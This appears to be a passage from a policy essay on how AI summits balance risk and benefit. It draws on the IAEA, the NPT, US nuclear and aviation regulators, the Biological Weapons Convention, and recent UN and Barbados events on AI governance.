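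Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that the Bridgetown organisers planned a second roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. The expected guests included ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives and the heads of AI safety institutes. A separate roundtable guarantees that people will discuss access, but it also lets them ask for wider access to models in one conversation and tighter limits in another without having to choose.

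Smaller groups have come closer. In May 2026, RAND and the organisation Helena brought fifteen people to Washington to turn proposed protections against AI-enabled biological threats into practical plans. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* lists health security, national security, biosecurity, AI and foreign policy among their fields. They discussed each measure's trade-offs, what it would need and how to tell whether it was working. But this was a workshop of experts in one country, and nobody there could make commitments for a government.

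A month later, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, held a public meeting on AI and biological threats. It later recommended a single programme of investment in vaccines, diagnostics, tests of AI models and checks on DNA orders, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. The British lab combines similar aims. People who work on biological threats seem to find it natural to treat medicine and security together, perhaps because the same vaccines are needed whether an outbreak came from an animal or a laboratory.

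Geneva would be a convenient place to try this between governments. WHO has its headquarters there, and the organisers plan to hold the 2027 summit back to back with AI for Good, which many health officials and researchers already attend. The organisers would need one afternoon, a few people who can speak for health ministries and security services, and a narrow question. They could start with the case of a researcher in Freetown who works on new antibiotics and has just been refused access to a restricted model, and ask who can vouch for her and how soon the company must reply.

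## What happened in older institutions charged with both promotion and safety?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps hospitals treat cancer with radiation and checks that countries don't turn civilian uranium and plutonium into bombs. The United States also combined promotion and safety regulation in nuclear power and aviation, but Congress later decided that an industry's regulators should not also promote it.

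### The agency and the treaty

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1953. He wanted countries with nuclear material to give some of it to an international body, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. All 82 states at the founding conference supported the agency's statute, in the middle of the Cold War. The IAEA's *Ten Years Old* dates the statute's entry into force to 29 July 1957.

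Article II of the IAEA's founding Statute sets two objectives. The agency must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. Under Article III, the agency supports research, supplies materials and trains scientists, with special attention to poorer regions. It also runs safeguards, which are the inspections, seals and cameras that show whether nuclear material has stayed in civilian use. The same article bars the agency from attaching political, economic or military conditions to its help if they conflict with the Statute.

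Both groups of countries help govern the agency. Its 35-member board reserves 13 seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference, where every member country has one vote, elects the other 22 by region. The elected members are a majority, but they can't pass a budget alone because that takes two thirds of the votes.

The Statute did not oblige every member to accept inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made inspections compulsory for most of the world. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material, and suppliers may sell them such material only under safeguards. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy as long as they keep the promise, and calls on countries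 to help others develop it if they can. Article VI adds a duty to negotiate towards disarmament.

The exchange of civilian nuclear help for a promise not to build weapons is looser than people often suggest, though it looks like issue linkage. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it belongs to the IAEA and receives technical help. In 2008, the main nuclear exporters agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which had also stayed outside the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. India accepted inspections at its civilian plants but kept its bombs. A country that had given up the option of a bomb in 1970 could reasonably ask what it had gained that India hadn't.

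### Money and staff

The IAEA has separate departments for safeguards and technical cooperation, each with its own head, under one director general, Rafael Grossi. The two activities also have different sources of funding. Members must pay dues to the regular budget, but most of the money for technical cooperation projects is voluntary. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives these amounts for 2026.

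| Activity | € million | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (safeguards) | 171.4 | Compulsory dues |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | Compulsory dues |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | Compulsory dues |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | Compulsory dues |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | Compulsory dues |
| Policy and administration | 94.6 | Compulsory dues |
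| Capital investment | 6.0 | Compulsory dues |
| Technical cooperation programme | 129.1 | Mostly voluntary |
| Planned activities and investments without funding | 187.6 | Donations the agency still has to find |

Verification takes 39 per cent of the agency's operational regular budget, far more than any other programme, but promotion receives more overall. The three promotional programmes in the regular budget come to €127.3 million. Adding the technical cooperation programme brings the total to €256.4 million, about one and a half times the amount for verification. However, about half of the promotional money depends on what governments choose to give.

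Members can also pay compulsory dues late. In June 2026, the European Union warned that the International Atomic Energy Agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August (*Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). More than half of the agency's members had not yet paid that year's dues. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). Members can lose their vote if they fall more than two years behind, so a large contributor can do considerable damage before it risks losing its vote.

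IAEA members also kept the 2026 regular budget at its 2025 level in euros, with no increase for inflation. The IAEA estimates that this amounts to a cut of €51.0 million over two years, compared with a proposal that would have kept pace with inflation. Meanwhile, the agency has more members and more nuclear material to check.

### A cancer programme

The agency launched its main cancer programme, Rays of Hope, in February 2022. More than 20 African countries then had no radiotherapy. Radiation can often cure cervical cancer if doctors find it early enough, but women in those countries had to travel abroad for radiotherapy or go without it. The programme helps governments plan cancer centres, obtain machines and train the staff.

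Besides a radiotherapy machine, a hospital needs a thick-walled room, reliable electricity, somebody to do repairs, and a medical physicist to work out the dose. Too little radiation leaves the tumour alive, and too much injures the patient. Since 1969, the IAEA and the WHO have run a postal service that checks doses. A hospital irradiates a small detector and posts it to a laboratory, which measures whether the machine gave the intended dose. The check protects patients and makes the treatment more likely to work.

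Radiotherapy also creates a security problem. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and four people died. That was an accident, but a terrorist could put similar material in a bomb to contaminate a city. A body that helps a hospital obtain such a source should also tell it how to guard the source and where to send it when it wears out. The IAEA employs experts in all of these areas, whereas a summit would have to invite them separately, and they might not meet.

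The programme is small. If a fully equipped centre cost €5 million, the agency's entire technical cooperation programme would pay for about 25 centres a year and leave nothing for farming, water or training. According to its budget, the agency has begun to test what trainees have learned and to survey them afterwards. These tests and surveys are more informative than a count of workshops, but they don't show how many patients live longer.

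### What inspectors found and missed

The Korea Times reports that about 800 inspectors, a figure that probably includes other safeguards staff, carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year. For decades, inspectors mainly checked what governments declared, by comparing a plant's accounts with the material in its stores, sealing containers and leaving cameras running.

In Iraq, this method worked at the declared sites but revealed almost nothing about the rest. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on a bomb, partly in buildings close to those they had been visiting. They did better in North Korea in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

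The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The European Union said in June 2026 that the agency cannot credibly assure others that a country has no undeclared material without these protocols. Even with wider powers, inspectors have depended on information from others. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Libya itself gave up its secret weapons programme in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States.

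Inspectors also can't work in a country that keeps them out. The bombing of Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 forced them to leave. On 2 July, Iran brought into force a law suspending their access, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2025). In September 2026, Grossi said the agency had done no checks on the ground in Iran for more than six months, except for one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* also reports that the agency had been unable to track Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent for more than a year. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is already done at 60. In Syria, Grossi said, the new government's cooperation had settled questions left over from the Assad years.

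Promotion has sometimes made nuclear proliferation worse. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The IAEA did not inspect that reactor, so the case is better evidence for safeguards than against promotion. But it also shows that a reactor supplied for research can help a country build a weapon sooner.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 within a decade or so. Inspections helped keep the number lower, but so did American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb, and some governments never wanted one. The IAEA's record shows that one body can do serious work on a catastrophic risk while also training cancer specialists, but not that the cancer programme made countries more willing to accept inspectors.

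### Developing countries' complaints

Developing countries have complained for decades about what they get from the bargain. The Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for them, told the agency's budget committee in May that technical cooperation still lacked "sufficient, assured and predictable resources". Voluntary contributions made up 34.7 per cent of the agency's revenue in 2025 and had fallen by 5.1 per cent in a year. The group wants the budget to treat promotion, safety and safeguards as equally important, and it wants any money saved on staff to go to technical cooperation.

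The complaint is practical as well as political. A health ministry may need five years to build a cancer centre and train people to run it, but a donor can lose interest after one. The Group of 77 also fears that appeals for other projects will hurt technical cooperation projects that the agency has approved but can't yet pay for.

In the same month, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* supported technical cooperation but emphasized that the agency has legal obligations on safeguards and will probably need more money to meet them. It also complained that nuclear security, which includes protecting material from theft, relies too heavily on donations. Some of the agency's work on reducing risks therefore depends on donations, as its work on medicine does. When money is short, a legal duty seems to protect an activity better than the activity's importance does.

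The other complaint is about access to technology. After India's test, the main exporters agreed on common limits for sensitive nuclear sales, especially of equipment to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Many developing countries think these limits break the promise in Article IV. The exporters reply that Article IV protects only peaceful uses. Both sides have a point, because an enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or, if run for longer, material for a bomb. The treaty doesn't specify how much of this technology a country may have, and governments have argued about it for over fifty years. An AI agreement that promised "the fullest access" to models with advanced skill in biology would start the same argument.

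### Two American regulators that also promoted an industry

The US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, paid for reactor research and, from 1954, both encouraged private nuclear power and licensed it. The commissioners promoting the industry therefore also had to decide whether a particular reactor was safe enough to open. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts questioned whether its rules for emergency cooling were strict enough. Critics said the commission treated safety objections as obstacles to the programme.

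Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, promotion and weapons to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The Act says that separating regulation from the old commission's other functions is in the public interest, and that each side should have the resources to do its job. Congress also wanted one agency to develop new sources of energy, because the oil crisis had begun the year before.

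It is hard to show that the split made reactors safer. Many employees moved to the new regulator and took their habits with them. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission concluded that some of the old enthusiasm for promotion still influenced the regulator. The rules then became stricter, probably more because of the accident than the reorganisation.

Critics later made the opposite complaint, that a regulator responsible only for safety had no reason to care about the electricity people lost when it delayed a plant. In 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. The US government now wants to add 300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, according to Dünya. This pressure may again make it difficult for the regulator to reject proposed plants.

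The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar double duty from 1958, when Congress told its predecessor to encourage civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators blamed the airline, its maintenance contractor and the regulator, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of cargo hold. Later that year, Congress removed the agency's explicit duty to promote the industry and made safety its highest priority.

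The lawmakers explained that they were responding to a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety, and did not mean to alter the agency's organisation or functions. Fatal airline crashes became much rarer in the United States over the next two decades, but better equipment, better training and a joint safety programme with the airlines could easily explain the decline.

The new mandate also didn't stop the regulator from depending on the companies it supervised. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that the agency had delegated too much of the aircraft's approval to Boeing employees. The agency had formally stopped promoting aviation more than twenty years earlier, but it still relied on Boeing for engineers and information, and hiring people who could check a manufacturer's work would have cost much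 more than changing the mandate.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the closest precedent for disputes about AI and biology. It bans biological weapons and, in Article X, gives its members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme for almost two decades.

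In the 1990s, members began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. Their mandate also covered peaceful cooperation, and the two subjects became difficult to separate. Many developing countries wanted stronger rights to technology and fewer export controls in return for accepting inspections. Western governments did not want to weaken controls on equipment that could help someone grow a pathogen. Each side therefore had a reason to withhold agreement on one subject until it got what it wanted on the other.

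The negotiations collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It did so mainly because American officials thought the inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. They would probably have objected to the inspections even if the protocol had not linked them to cooperation. But years of argument over export controls had left the draft with fewer enthusiastic defenders.

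In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried again, setting up a working group on several subjects, including verification. They also agreed to develop two new mechanisms, one for cooperation under Article X and one to review advances in science. In December 2024, the group failed to agree on setting them up. It decides by consensus, so one government that objects to one part can block the whole package. Better disease surveillance in poor countries could have gone ahead without any agreement on inspecting laboratories.

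Article X may still have kept some governments interested in the convention. A country with no biological weapons and few laboratories gains little from meetings that cover only inspections. But such countries have never received a reliable programme of help in return for staying involved, and the convention still has no inspectors.

### How a summit differs from these bodies

A regulator can grant a company valuable permissions, such as approval to open a reactor or sell an aircraft, so the company has a reason to befriend officials, hire them later or supply the information they depend on. An AI summit issues no licences, and a company that dislikes a declaration can ignore it, so capture by industry is a smaller danger. The host's commercial interests and competition for leaders' time are more likely to weaken the summit's work on risk.

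The American experience applies more directly to national governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, while the government's new biosecurity lab relies partly on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials who need a company's help to develop vaccines may find it harder to publish bad news about its models, though nobody has shown that this affects the tests. The people who judge a model should therefore not have to answer to the people who negotiate the credits, but both groups could still attend the same summit.

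A summit also lacks what lets the IAEA pursue two aims at once. During the war in Ukraine, agency staff have lived at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and produced more than 360 public reports, according to The Korea Times. Even a well-run summit couldn't do this, because its staff leave when it ends.

Legal duties also help the agency keep working when its members fail to agree at a conference. Members normally adopt five resolutions a year on its main activities, including peaceful uses, safeguards and technical cooperation. In September 2026, they agreed on none, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted in РИА Новости's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, said it was the second year of failure and complained that members had still passed political resolutions on North Korea, Ukraine and the Middle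 East (in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Ulyanov sees alarming trends of crisis nature within IAEA*). Russia is a party to some of these disputes, but the European Union's *EU Statement* confirms that members left some resolutions unadopted in 2025 and adds that the 2024 versions stayed in effect. The European Union also regretted that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text.

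None of this cancelled the safeguards agreements. Inspectors could keep working, and a hospital waiting for a medical physicist didn't need a new resolution. By contrast, when the Paris summit left out the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul, no earlier rule remained in force.

Some lessons still apply to a forum without inspectors or a budget. If its work on medicine relies on donations while its work on risk has secure funding, or the reverse, its members can't honestly claim to treat the two equally. Checks should cover what companies and governments haven't declared, since Iraq's declared sites were in good order. If progress on one subject always has to wait for the other, a dispute about inspections can delay a vaccine programme that nobody opposes.

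### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

Politicians, academics and companies began to call for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. Guterres and the Pope were among them, but few early proposals went into much detail, and critics soon attacked the comparison. Belfield tried to supply the details by proposing an International AI Agency, whose mandate copies Article II of the IAEA's statute but replaces atomic energy with frontier AI. To promote AI's benefits, the agency would train people, help countries build computing infrastructure and choose joint projects for the public good.

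Belfield answers three objections. The first is that the main powers don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. He replies that they already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that independent tests will provide better evidence. The hacking incidents of 2026 provided some, but the United States still opposes a global regulator, and governments can agree that a technology is dangerous while refusing to let foreigners inspect it.

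The second objection is that software is intangible, so inspectors can't check it the way they check uranium. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous physical resources. He expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could use five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. He also describes a way to monitor a data centre remotely, in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with unreported training may not answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

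This is a good answer for training but not for the finished model. An inspector can lock up plutonium and weigh it to check whether any is missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Once a developer publishes a model's files, no inspector can account for all the copies.

The third objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield thinks most assessments of the agency are favourable, and its record outside Iraq and Iran gives him some support. Its slow start is a more serious problem for the comparison, because AI developers can release several generations of models in the time it takes to negotiate one protocol. The agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and governments took decades to accept more intrusive inspections.

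An AI inspector would also lack a settled unit of measurement. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and that quantity doesn't shrink much from year to year. For AI, most proposals count the calculations used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds for international oversight that ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, which was already above all of them. Better algorithms can also produce the same ability with fewer calculations, so some proposals would have members review the threshold every year, and others every few months.

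Tests of a model's abilities could help, but Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute does not think current tests can certify a model as safe. They also describe Righetti's argument that a poor result is more informative than a good one. A model that can't answer basic questions about pathogens is probably no help to someone who wants to make one, but a model that answers them well may still be no help in the laboratory. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that a model is safe, so that inspectors don't have to prove it is dangerous, though this would give developers a strong interest in who designs the proof.

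A treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also focus inspections on the wrong countries. The nuclear treaty puts its strictest duties on countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The most dangerous unreleased AI models are in the leading countries, so a copy of the nuclear arrangement would cover countries such as Ghana but not the laboratories in California and Beijing. Belfield's agency would monitor the leading developers too. That makes it more useful than a straight copy, but the United States and China would have to accept more oversight than either accepted over nuclear weapons.

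Belfield wants to build the agency in stages. National institutes would test models, work out common methods and share results. The AI summits would then agree on safeguards, after which the agency would monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. The institutes have made some progress with the early stages, but the summits have not agreed on shared thresholds. Governments cannot properly begin the later stages until they know what they are checking for.

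Founders of such an agency would also have to decide how to fund its work on benefits. If compulsory dues paid for inspectors while training and computing time depended on donors, a health ministry in Malawi would have to plan its AI projects around uncertain contributions, as it now does for radiotherapy.

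## Which arrangements give both subjects a protected place?

Unlike the IAEA, an AI summit has no separate departments for risks and benefits, so its organisers have to protect a subject in other ways. They can reserve a session for it, give it a separate group of members, or let someone other than the host write its agenda. How well these work depends on who attends, who sets each agenda, who reports on the results, and what happens when a safety measure would deprive people of a benefit.

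### Three scopes for the AI summits

Velasco and colleagues published their memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. They thought an international effort needs a clear scope. Their example was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its negotiators didn't have to discuss every other kind of pollution. The memo compares three scopes for the AI summits, all of which include advanced AI.

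The narrowest arrangement covers only the safety of advanced AI, as the Bletchley summit mostly did. It would let participants concentrate on the most serious risks, but some governments might feel that it ignored what the technology could do for them.

A wider scope adds the opportunities that advanced AI brings, such as faster scientific discovery, and the question of how countries can get fair access to them. The memo cites Seoul as a precedent. This scope still leaves out many useful medical tools because they don't use advanced AI. The program that checks a cough for signs of tuberculosis, for example, is probably much simpler than a frontier model. A summit with this scope could discuss whether a frontier model might help find a new tuberculosis drug, but not how to get the cough test into clinics, which many health ministers would care about more.

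The widest scope, which France chose, adds subjects that aren't specific to advanced AI, such as ordinary cybersecurity and misinformation. Delegates at a summit on advanced AI could discuss whether a new model is much better than people at persuading voters. Under the French approach, they could also debate whether a social network should remove a doctored photograph. Velasco and colleagues expected the widest scope to bring in many more technology companies and their old disputes about social media, drawing attention away from the few firms that build frontier models.

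The memo recommends advanced AI plus its opportunities, with a separate track for each.

### The two-track model

Track 1 would work on the safety and governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders and the compatibility of national rules. Track 2 would explore how advanced AI can serve the public interest.

To qualify for Track 1, countries would be assessed on their AI capabilities, their legal authority over leading developers, their number of experts, and the laws they have or are preparing. The members would review these criteria from time to time. Based on the criteria, the memo suggests Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the UK, the US and the European Union. Leading AI companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would be open to a wider set of countries, either invited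 by the host or proposed by a steering committee of Track 1 members.

The suggested list of Track 1 members includes China, which was missing from the smaller group that discussed testing at Bletchley. It includes no country from Africa or Latin America, although Kenya helped to found the international network of AI safety institutes and Brazil co-chaired the safety group in New Delhi. The membership matters beyond Track 1 because members would also choose the summit's hosts and be the only countries allowed to bid. The memo calls for the summit to move from region to region, but with this membership it could never go to Africa. Switzerland isn't on the list either, so it could not have offered Geneva unless the members had first admitted it.

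The Track 1 countries would write their own agenda, and the host would write only Track 2's. A host that wanted a trade fair could fill Track 2 with exhibitors, but it would still have to hold the Track 1 meeting on frontier models. Benefits would also have a guaranteed place, but with less continuity, since each new host could change the Track 2 agenda.

The memo advises governments to concentrate their political declarations on Track 1, though Track 2 could produce other outputs. This may not hurt medicine much, since a sentence about antibiotics in a declaration achieves little. A funded project would be better, but it would need a sponsor, and a host with a two-day event to run may not find one.

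Velasco and colleagues suggest keeping a small core team from one summit to the next, and holding meetings of ministers and experts in between, to follow up on earlier promises. If such a team had existed in 2025, it would have been responsible for asking what happened to the risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul. Following up on Track 2 would be harder, because the new host may not have invited anyone who can answer questions about, for example, last year's medical data project.

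### Who decides on risks for everyone else?

The main objection is that a few countries would decide on risks that everyone faces while the rest discussed benefits. The memo quotes the usual complaint that exclusive groups are "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world". Ghana, for example, would discuss AI for farming in Track 2 while the countries in Track 1 discussed what a developer must do before releasing a model that could help criminals empty Ghanaian bank accounts.

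The authors reply that a smaller group is more likely to reach an agreement that changes something. They also say that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly, and that the summits shouldn't duplicate those institutions. They want regular contact with the UN and ways to make sure the summits' results meet the needs of the global south.

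The point about size has some force. Ghana would be safer if fifteen governments actually tested frontier models than if 190 signed a text that required nothing. But even if Ghana benefits from the arrangement, it can still fairly complain that nobody asked it. The point about other institutions was weak when the memo came out, because the UN's dialogue on AI had not yet met. It is stronger now, although the UN can't make Track 1 reply to what Ghana says there.

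A place in Track 2 may also bring little influence over Track 1. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found that governments gradually let more researchers and civil society groups into the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, but that these participants still had little effect on agendas and decisions, especially if they came from outside the rich countries. This evidence concerns organisations rather than governments, which have more ways to make themselves heard. Still, a delegation that attends only the meeting on benefits would have even less chance to influence the one on risks.

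The proposal is good on effectiveness but incomplete on fairness. Adding a few elected members, like those on the IAEA's board, could fix much of this. Four would bring Track 1 to twenty members, still far fewer than the ninety that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The elected members could help write the agenda and the general rules without seeing the details of how a particular model got past its safeguards. American officials might object even to that, but they would find it hard to justify treating general rules, such as one on reporting incidents, as military secrets.

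### Bridgetown's two roundtables

The organisers in Barbados tried a simpler arrangement, putting the two subjects in separate roundtables on the same day, 23 November 2026, for the same participants. The UN had expected about 150 people, in person and online, and Berliner Zeitung reported more than 250.

In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Goldberg interviewed Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy, about the plan. The first roundtable was about managing risk, including testing models, learning from incidents, preparing for emergencies and building national expertise. The second was about access, inclusion, and the languages and cultures that AI systems represent. Gill said that risks arise wherever people use AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only at the frontier. The Bridgetown session on risk therefore had a broader scope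 than Track 1 would.

It also had a different host, Barbados, which has no frontier developer to protect. Prime Minister Mia Mottley asked whether an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Berliner Zeitung reports that she thought it should. Governments with large AI companies have less reason to raise that question, which is a practical argument for including other countries in talks about risk.

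On risk, the main result was António Guterres's call for a common framework, which he worded in two ways. In his speech, he wanted member states "to develop within the next year" a framework with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the press conference afterwards, he called on them only "to begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX. Governments could begin discussions almost immediately, but developing a framework in a year would be quick by UN standards. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

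Gill said the framework might contain common terms, comparable tests, and shared reports of serious incidents and near misses. If testers in Kenya and Japan find the same fault in a model but describe it differently, neither may realise that the other has seen it. He listed three meetings in 2027 where governments could take the work further: the second UN Dialogue in New York in May, the Geneva summit in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December, which falls just after the year is up.

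Guterres also used the summit to promote his fund for AI capacity-building. Mediafax's *Secretarul general al ONU solicită 3 miliarde* reports that he had already asked for three billion dollars in New Delhi in February, for skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than one per cent of a single large technology company's annual revenue. A UN-supported network of 27 training and expertise centres exists in five regions and could use some of the money if it came.

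A minister's speech gives some idea of the roundtable on access, apparently titled "AI for Humanity". Noura Al Kaabi of the United Arab Emirates said that AI should reflect the languages and cultures of the people who use it. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, which naturally concentrates on its own minister, she then described her country's AI lessons in schools, its Arabic model and another model for the Emirati dialect. These may be excellent projects, but a country without its own model would want to know whether it could use the Emirati method, and at what price.

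The separate roundtables gave each subject its own time, and because there was no negotiated text, reluctant governments couldn't weaken the wording. But no government had yet taken responsibility for the framework or the fund. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

There are two small signs that having everyone at one event helped. The Finnish government, which had helped launch the Call for Control in September, afterwards stressed the need to share AI's benefits more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The second is a paper on capacity-building that the UN's scientific panel published the day before the event. ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026) reports that the paper shows how countries are getting better at testing AI in their own languages and cultures. Like the tests in Haitian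 Creole, this work is useful to people on both sides, and it came from neither roundtable.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN separates evidence from policy rather than risks from benefits. One General Assembly resolution created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to respond.

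The panel's forty members have to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and present a summary to the Dialogue each year. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on risks, so the panel could fill a gap by examining benefits, such as which diagnostic tools work in poor clinics. But forty people will struggle to cover everything from pathogens to school tutoring, and they may neglect risks or benefits without meaning to. If each annual summary had to include a chapter on the best-supported benefits and another on the most serious risks, readers would notice when one was thin.

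A single panel that studies both subjects can also examine cases where they conflict. Its members could estimate how many researchers would lose access to a model under a proposed restriction, and how much harder the restriction would make an attack. But because its reports have to be non-prescriptive, the panel can't recommend that governments adopt or reject the restriction.

The Dialogue is for discussing cooperation and sharing experience. Its agenda covers safety, access, human rights, open models and the compatibility of national rules, and separate teams led the work on different themes. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), a commentary by one of those leaders, argues that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. In a United Nations transcript, a co-chair of a UN session on compatible rules said, "The world does not need more AI principles."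 She said it lacked a common way to prove that people were following them. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, which doesn't provide one.

The Dialogue's first session, in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries. According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres later said in Bridgetown that 111 of them had never taken part in a debate on AI before. That can't be literally true, because 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, leaving only about 103 UN members that had not. He was probably thinking of a narrower kind of discussion. Even so, the Dialogue reached dozens of countries that the AI summits had not.

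It has had less success with the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today. The US sent only working-level officials to the Dialogue. This matters more for work on catastrophic risk than for medicine, because health ministries can agree on a common format for X-ray records without American cooperation but can't inspect a model in California without it.

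### Geneva and AI for Good

Switzerland plans to hold its June 2027 summit back to back with AI for Good, so people can attend both on one trip. This helps a lot if a small government can pay for only one flight, because its diplomat can meet the ministers and also see which farming and medical tools are ready to use. The UN did something similar in July 2026, when the Dialogue and AI for Good both took place in Geneva.

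The two events have different organisers, so there would still be a large event on benefits even if the Swiss parliament persuaded the government to spend most of the summit on extreme risks. The pairing resembles the two-track model, except that anyone can attend the part on benefits and no committee of AI powers controls the part on risks.

The weakness is that the summit's organisers may decide that AI for Good has dealt with medicine. Medicine would then have exhibitors and an audience but no minister who can change the law. Ministers might also prefer to tour the exhibition and leave safety to a few specialists.

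The order of the events could matter too. Suppose regulators from ten countries meet at AI for Good and agree to share their assessments of medical tools. If the summit comes afterwards, they can ask their ministers to approve the plan that week. If the summit comes first, the ministers will already have left, and the plan may have to wait for the next summit in the United Arab Emirates. The organisers could avoid this delay by collecting proposals from AI for Good participants in the spring and naming a minister to answer each proposal.

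A short list of what governments could and could not agree on at the UN Dialogue in New York in May would be a better starting point for Geneva than more speeches about trust. Hickok and colleagues want Geneva to keep the needs of poorer countries on the main agenda, and complain that New Delhi created no way to track whether anyone kept the voluntary commitments made there. Requiring the same people to report in New York and again in Geneva would make it harder for them to lose track of those commitments.

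### Regional and bilateral talks

Governments can also discuss AI in much smaller groups. In October 2026, Ireland held an AI summit in Dublin as part of its presidency of the Council of the European Union. UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented* describes a declaration about strengthening Europe's AI industry by investing in infrastructure and supporting European companies. Most of this concerns the benefits of AI, or at least business interests.

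Europe can hold such a summit because it deals with much of the risk elsewhere. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that the EU had begun its first enforcement actions under the AI Act by asking the providers of advanced models for safety information. Those companies have to answer regardless of what the Dublin summit discussed. A law protects a subject better than a place on an agenda does, because a new host can't drop the law by choosing another theme. But a law protects only the subjects it covers, and protesters outside the Dublin summit complained that it had paid too little attention to lost jobs and the environmental effects of data centres.

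The European approach is of limited use to others. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75 per cent, so the EU's power over foreign companies depends on their wanting to sell there. A smaller market would have much less power. A plan for European industry also gives Zambia no investment or computing time.

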